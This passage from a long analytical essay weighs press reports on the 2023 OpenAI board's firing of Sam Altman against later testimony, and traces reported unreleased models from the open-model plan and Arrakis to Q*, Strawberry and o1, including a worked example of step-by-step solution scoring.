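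The *New York Times* described something less grand. Its story, which Willison (2023), in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, called the first reporting to offer him "a glimmer of an explanation", had the directors fighting for more than a year, among other things over who should replace departed members. That deadlock had left only six of them. The *Times* also reported, from three people, that a group of researchers had asked the board to push Altman out in 2021, failed, and left to form Anthropic. On this account Altman had lost the trust of senior colleagues before, well ahead of ChatGPT. (Yet another explanation, an alleged letter to the board about the project called Q*, surfaced only after Altman's return.)

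### Early denials and the WilmerHale review

By Saturday morning, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, had contradicted the safety explanation in an internal memo. He told staff that the board had not acted over anything related to the company's safety practices, and blamed a breakdown in communication. Early on Monday, Shear (2023) wrote publicly that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job, and that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". He called its reasoning "completely different". He also wrote that he would not have accepted the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models, which counts against the idea that the directors wanted to stop selling them.

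Shear may not have known the full story, because he had been in the job for only a few hours. During his two days there, he threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. So the directors had given him a reason for the firing, but apparently no proof. The word "specific" does leave room for a general worry about safety, as some readers pointed out, but that reading fits poorly with "completely different". In a later interview, Shear said he saw no significant difference between Altman's beliefs and the board's about the dangers of AI or how soon they might arrive.

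WilmerHale finished its review in March 2024, after dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents, according to OpenAI. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* reported the finding that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Bret Taylor, the new chair, said that the old board had acted in good faith and that its concerns had not been about product safety or security, OpenAI's finances, or statements to customers. OODA Loop (2024) quoted him as saying it was "simply a breakdown in trust". Lightcap's memo had used a similar phrase, so The Information had reported a better explanation within sixteen hours of publishing the safety story.

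The review deserves some weight, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI published only a summary. The committee in charge consisted of Taylor and Larry Summers, who had both joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. A finding that the old board had been right to fire him would have been awkward for them. "Product safety" is also narrower than the long-term safety of AI, which was Sutskever's concern.

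### The testimony in Musk v. Altman

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and the company of abandoning its charitable mission. Although the firing was a side issue, the case put most of the people involved in it under oath.

Sutskever was deposed first, on 1 October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questions him about a memo he had written for the board in 2023, including screenshots he had attached as evidence. The memo was 52 pages long, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. Reuters reported that at the trial in May 2026, Sutskever confirmed that he had prepared the memo at the board's request and that it accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of "undermining and pitting executives against one another".

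Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, so since at least mid-November 2022, about two weeks before the release of ChatGPT. The Information guessed that he objected to Altman rushing to build a "billion-dollar business", but that business did not yet exist when he began to want Altman gone. He could have come to object to it later, but it can't have started his doubts.

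Helen Toner, another director, testified by video that the process began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her. "A phrase we used was 'a pattern of behavior,' so no one single cause," she said, according to Newsday (2026). The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight. McCauley cited similar concerns and added complaints from senior managers. She said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe what Altman told them.

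Mira Murati, the technology chief who was interim chief executive until Shear replaced her, is in some ways the most useful witness, because she criticised Altman but still wanted him to stay. She testified that he said one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, and that he was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But she pressed the directors for a fuller justification of the firing, and feared that the company would fall apart. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Murati said Musk was the one creating chaos. This is probably an error, since Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, the year she joined the company.

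Sutskever's later testimony also suggests that he changed sides during the crisis because he regretted the consequences of the firing, not because he had withdrawn the accusations in the memo. On the Monday after the firing he wrote, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions" (Fortune, 2023), which could easily have been read as a retraction. Under oath, he explained that he had signed the letter supporting Altman to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026).

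Altman rejected the accusations. According to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026), he testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He spoke of "misunderstandings", said he had not known of some of the specific accusations, criticised how the board had handled his removal, and called the episode an "incredible betrayal".

On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Goldman (2026) noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jurors did not rule on the merits, and the verdict form shows that they answered only the questions about timing. The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk said he would appeal. Even a verdict on the merits would have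 concerned OpenAI's charitable duties and might not have decided whether Altman lied to his directors.

### Did safety matter after all?

There is a reasonable case that safety concerns contributed to the firing, since some of what the directors thought Altman was dishonest about was safety. Toner said in a 2024 interview that Altman had on multiple occasions given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could hardly tell how well those processes worked. Sutskever objected that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence). McCauley worried about weak oversight when she thought the stakes were about to get much higher. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the board.

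Molo went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. This claim should count for less because it was a lawyer's allegation, which he put to an expert on nonprofits as an assumption, and the jury never had to decide whether it was true.

Still, all of this describes a different dispute from the one in The Information's story, which was about how fast to go. The directors complained that they could not rely on what their chief executive told them, and such distrust can divide people who agree completely about the dangers of AI. Musk's side had a strong reason to emphasize a conflict between safety and profit, since it argued that OpenAI had given up its mission for money, but the testimony that reached the press was mostly about lying and management.

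The arguments among employees probably happened much as The Information described them, and no later evidence contradicts that part of the report. Its explanation of why the board fired Altman was a plausible first guess, which the reporters marked as a guess, but it was at best incomplete. Safety made it more serious that Altman could not be trusted, but the distrust itself seems to have come from how he dealt with his colleagues and his board.

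## Unreleased models, from the open-source plan to Q*

Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, but later events help to check three of The Information's smaller stories about such models and much of its most famous one, about the project called Q*.

### Three earlier reports

On 15 May 2023 The Information reported that OpenAI was preparing to release an open-source language model. In 2023 "open-source" usually meant open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run the model's trained parameters. According to a Reuters report published by TechCentral, The Information cited one person with knowledge of the plan and said the model was unlikely to compete with GPT.

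An email made public in *Musk v. Altman* shows that the source was describing a real ambition. On 1 October 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and to do it "before Stability or someone else does", according to the text Willison quoted. Stability AI was the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Altman thought the release would discourage others from publishing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding.

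Meta did release an open model first, Llama 2, in July 2023. Goldman (2025) reported in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* that Altman announced an open model only in spring 2025, OpenAI's first since GPT-2 in 2019. The Information was right about the plan, but its story was no help in predicting the release, since Willison was reviewing the finished models more than two years later, on 5 August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after that and kept it closed.

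The second story was much more accurate about timing. On 18 September, Victor, citing one person with knowledge of the situation, wrote in The Information that OpenAI was racing to add image features to GPT-4 before Google released Gemini, its own multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text). OpenAI had previewed the features in March but had given them only to Be My Eyes, which makes technology for people who are blind or have low vision. The Decoder's *OpenAI could answer Google's Gemini with GPT-Vision and "Gobi"* mentioned a *New York Times* report that OpenAI was worried about misuse for facial recognition, and speculated that the launch might come at OpenAI's conference on 6 November. OpenAI announced image input for paying ChatGPT users on 25 September, a week after Victor's story, and Google announced Gemini on 6 December.

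The same report mentioned Gobi, a model OpenAI was considering that would be multimodal from the start. Training had not begun, and Gobi might or might not become GPT-5. OpenAI never released a product called Gobi. In May 2024 it released GPT-4o, which it described as trained on text, images and sound together. GPT-4o fits the description of Gobi, but so would almost any later model from a large laboratory, and the report was so tentative that later releases could hardly contradict it.

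On 17 October, Victor and Holmes reported in The Information that OpenAI had abandoned a model codenamed Arrakis by the middle of the year. Engineers had started work on it around the time ChatGPT became popular. It was supposed to make the chatbot cheaper to run, and to show Microsoft how quickly OpenAI could produce new models while the two companies finished negotiating their $10 billion deal.

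OpenAI intended Arrakis to save money through sparsity. A sparse model uses only part of its network on each piece of text, rather than the whole network as a dense model does. In a common design, some layers contain many blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each word or fragment of a word. If a layer has 16 experts of equal size and the router picks two, the layer does about an eighth of the calculation it would do with all 16. The computer still has to hold all 16 in memory, so costs fall by less than the amount of calculation does. Whether Arrakis used this exact design is not public.

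Accounts of the failure differ. Victor and Holmes wrote that the model "didn't run as efficiently as the company expected", whereas The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly canceled "Arrakis", its more efficient GPT-4 level AI model* attributed it to "quality issues" and insufficient performance. These are different faults, since a model can give good answers but use too much compute. "Performance" can refer to either, so The Decoder may have misread the original report. It also relayed from that report that OpenAI's team spent a month on fixes before the leadership gave up, and that it was unclear why sparsity had worked in early tests but failed in the larger model. The Decoder also repeated an anonymous leaker's claims that Arrakis could generate video and act as an autonomous agent, which made a cost-cutting project sound much more ambitious.

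The Arrakis story has had the least confirmation of the three, because companies rarely announce projects they have abandoned. Researchers had reportedly moved on to a faster version of GPT-4, and on 6 November OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, at a third of GPT-4's price for input text. The announcement is consistent with the report but doesn't prove that Arrakis existed.

### The Q* report

On 22 November, the day after Altman agreed to return, The Information published "OpenAI Made an AI Breakthrough Before Altman Firing, Stoking Excitement and Concern". According to the story, as quoted in Understanding AI's _The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q* project_, OpenAI had made an advance that would let it "develop far more powerful artificial intelligence models". Researchers had used the advance to build Q*, a model "able to solve math problems that it hadn't seen before".

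The Decoder reported in *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* that Sutskever led the research and that Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, two of the researchers who resigned on the night of the firing, built on his work. A demonstration had been circulating inside OpenAI for several weeks. The Information traced the idea to GPT-Zero, a project Sutskever started in 2021 to give a language model more time and computing power to work out an answer. It also reported that the advance involved training on computer-generated data and that some people inside the company worried about a lack of safeguards. HuffPost repeated the reporting about safeguards.

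The claim that Q* could solve problems it "hadn't seen before" matters more than the difficulty of the maths. A language model can answer a familiar problem by reproducing something from its training data, so success on new problems is better evidence of reasoning. The problems were at grade-school level, according to Reuters. GPT-4 had scored 92% on a standard set of grade-school word problems in March, although OpenAI had included some of that set's practice problems in the model's training data. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI board's ouster of Sam Altman followed potential AGI breakthrough* (2023) pointed out that existing systems could already solve such problems, but that Q* appeared to use a more sophisticated method.

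### The letter that Reuters had not seen

*OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Reuters, 2023) made a different claim on the same day. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that several staff researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. The sources called the letter one factor in a longer list of grievances that led to the firing. Reuters had not seen the letter, its presumed writers did not respond, and the sources did not specify the safety concerns in it. Only one person described Q* itself, saying that the model needed "vast computing resources". Multiple sources confirmed that OpenAI had an "AI scientist" team working on reasoning, which was the best-supported detail but a minor one.

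The evidence that OpenAI confirmed the letter is weaker than it seems. One source told Reuters that Mira Murati had acknowledged both Q* and the letter in a message to staff, after Reuters contacted the company. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that Murati had only told employees what the media stories were about, without commenting on their accuracy. If so, her message was evidence only that Reuters was about to publish a story about a letter, not that the letter existed. Slashdot's *OpenAI Researchers Warned Board of AI Breakthrough Ahead of CEO Ouster* preserves an earlier version of the Reuters article, which made the stronger claim that Murati told employees a letter "was sent to the board".

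A person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board never received such a letter, and that research progress "didn't play a role in Altman's sudden firing". Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* quoted the denial and noted that it relied on one source against Reuters' two. That difference does not settle much, because people who wrote a letter would know that it existed, while a director would know whether the board had received it. Both accounts could be true if the letter reached only one director or nobody at all. An OpenAI spokesperson also told *The Atlantic* that researchers' concerns had not prompted the board's actions, though the company had a clear interest in denying that they had.

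### How the two stories became one

The Information had reported a technical advance and some internal unease, while Reuters had reported a letter and linked it to Altman's firing. Other coverage soon merged the two reports into a single story in which the board discovered a dangerous machine and fired Altman. The Peak's *OpenAI and the Case of the Mystery Letter* wrongly credited the letter to both newsrooms. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s 'superintelligent' AI leap nearly caused the company to collapse* wrongly credited Reuters with The Information's details about Sutskever's role and computer-generated data. It also said the letter was thought to have "triggered the board into action", although Reuters' sources had called it one factor among several.

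Other articles changed the story in stranger ways. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, correctly described a letter to the board near the top of his *Fortune* article but later wrote that Murati had acknowledged a letter "sent by the board". International Business Times' *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter* claimed both that Murati had told staff the letter led to the firing and that the board had acted to stop Altman from releasing the model. Neither claim is in Reuters' article. TechRadar's *OpenAI's reported 'superintelligence' breakthrough is so big it nearly destroyed the company* suggested, based only on The Information's report, that OpenAI might have "solved the 'superintelligence' problem".

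Some outlets were more careful about attribution. HuffPost attributed each claim to the newsroom that made it, and The Decoder said that The Information had not reported on the letter.

Palazzolo tried to restore the distinction in her newsletter for The Information the following week. She wrote that Reuters had suggested the discovery could "threaten humanity", "although our article was a tad more circumspect". Her comparison is fair with regard to the letter. But The Information's own headline had placed the breakthrough "Before Altman Firing". Like the wording of its safety story, the headline was accurate about the order of events but encouraged readers to infer a causal link.

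The newsletter also featured Gary Marcus, who mocked the excitement by pointing to a Bing answer that denied that Australia exists. However, a wrong answer from a released product is not evidence about an unreleased one.

### A likely method

OpenAI did not explain Q*, so outsiders looked at what it had already published. One obvious candidate was *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a May 2023 paper by Lightman, Kosaraju, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI. In the paper's method, a language model writes many solutions to a problem. A second model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the product of those probabilities is the solution's score. The system submits the highest-scoring solution.

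Suppose a family buys two adult tickets at $12 each and three child tickets at half price. The correct total is $42. The scores below are invented, but the calculation is the one in the paper.

| Solution | Steps, with the second model's score for each | Answer | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 12 = 24 (0.98); 3 × 6 = 18 (0.97); 24 + 18 = 42 (0.99) | $42 | 0.94 |
| B | 2 × 12 = 24 (0.98); 3 × 12 = 36 (0.05); 24 + 36 = 60 (0.98) | $60 | 0.05 |
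| C | 2 × 12 = 26 (0.04); 3 × 6 = 16 (0.05); 26 + 16 = 42 (0.99) | $42 | 0.002 |

The system picks A. Scoring the steps helps with solution C, because its two mistakes cancel out and a check of the final answer alone would have passed it.

Lightman and colleagues trained their scoring model on about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. In their test, a version of GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and the scoring model picked one solution to each based on its steps. This solved 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a scoring model trained only on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The method can't help if every attempt is wrong, and writing 1,860 solutions takes a great deal of computing. That heavy use of computing fits both Reuters' description of Q* and The Information's description of GPT-Zero.

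The connection between this paper and Q* was conjecture in 2023, as was the popular theory that the name combined Q-learning, a technique for learning by trial and error, with A*, a search algorithm.

### From Q* to o1

Altman came close to confirming the project a week after the reports. When The Verge asked him about Q*, he declined to comment on "that unfortunate leak" and said of research in general that he expected progress to "continue to be significant". BGR's _Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q* AI Breakthrough?_ discussed whether this counted as confirmation. The word "leak" suggests that the reports weren't fabricated, but he confirmed none of the details.

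In July 2024 Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Strawberry, "formerly known as Q*", in a passage that Siegler quoted on the blog Spyglass. Two sources said they had seen demonstrations earlier that year of a system that answered science and maths questions that were beyond any model then on sale. Digital Trends' *OpenAI Project Strawberry* recounted that Reuters compared Strawberry with STaR, a Stanford technique in which a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats the process. The good solutions become new training data, which would explain why The Information had heard about computer-generated data.

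OpenAI released the first version of the model as o1 on 12 September 2024. Bloomberg's Metz (2024) reported that it was known internally as Strawberry and spent more time computing before it answered. OpenAI said it used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to teach o1 to reason at length, try different approaches and correct itself. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those on ordinary training.

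So the outside explanation was about half right. The o1 model does much of its work within a single long attempt and does not need a second model to choose among thousands, though choosing still improved its results. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, OpenAI reported that its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of problems and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt at each. When a learned scoring function picked from 1,000 attempts, o1 reached 93%.

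The names in o1's credits match as well. OpenAI credited Sutskever as a "foundational contributor" to o1, although he had left the company four months before the model's release, and listed Pachocki and Sidor among the project's leaders. The foundational contributors also include four of the ten people who wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*: Lightman, Kosaraju, Karl Cobbe and Sutskever.

OpenAI's Noam Brown has confirmed the name Strawberry, which he called a random word in a post that Willison quoted. The link from Q* to Strawberry depended on Reuters' reporting until Jerry Tworek, another leader of the o1 work, left OpenAI in January 2026 and gave an interview to the podcast Core Memory. The hosts wrote in the notes to that episode, *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), that he had "worked on Q* before it was Strawberry before it was o1". The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher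 says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* gives the same sequence.

Brown has also suggested why an idea from 2021 took so long to produce results. In an interview discussed in Iwasawa's *OpenAIを揺るがしたreasoningモデル開発の裏側* (2025), he said that a model needs a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps it. Iwasawa puts that level at about GPT-4. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, so on this account GPT-Zero started before there was a model good enough to benefit from it.

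### Was the advance real?

The Information described the importance of Q* well, and the researchers who got excited over its grade-school maths were right to care more about the method than the score. Within ten months OpenAI had released a model that grew out of the project, and other companies soon adopted the approach. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, said in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that OpenAI had worked on reasoning for years, and that Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic followed "in just a few months".

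Some of them expected too much. Tworek once believed that scaling up reinforcement learning would lead directly to artificial general intelligence, but he now thinks getting there also requires models that keep learning after training. The exact state of Q* in November 2023 is also still uncertain, because o1 only shows the research after most of another year's work.

### Did it lead to the firing?

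Q* was probably not the main cause of Altman's removal. Sutskever had been thinking about removing him for at least a year, while the Q* demonstration had been circulating for weeks. The demonstration could have affected the timing of the vote, but it can't have started the process. Helen Toner, another director, testified that there was no single cause.

Sutskever's position also makes the letter an odd explanation. He was a director and led the research, so at least one board member knew about Q* without needing a letter. The other directors may have known much less. Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, and told the court that she was used to the board being poorly informed, as Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial. She might therefore have first learned of Q* from a letter by worried staff, which would have added to the directors' complaint that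 Altman did not keep them informed. That is the most plausible version of Reuters' claim, but it still depends on a letter that no newsroom has produced.
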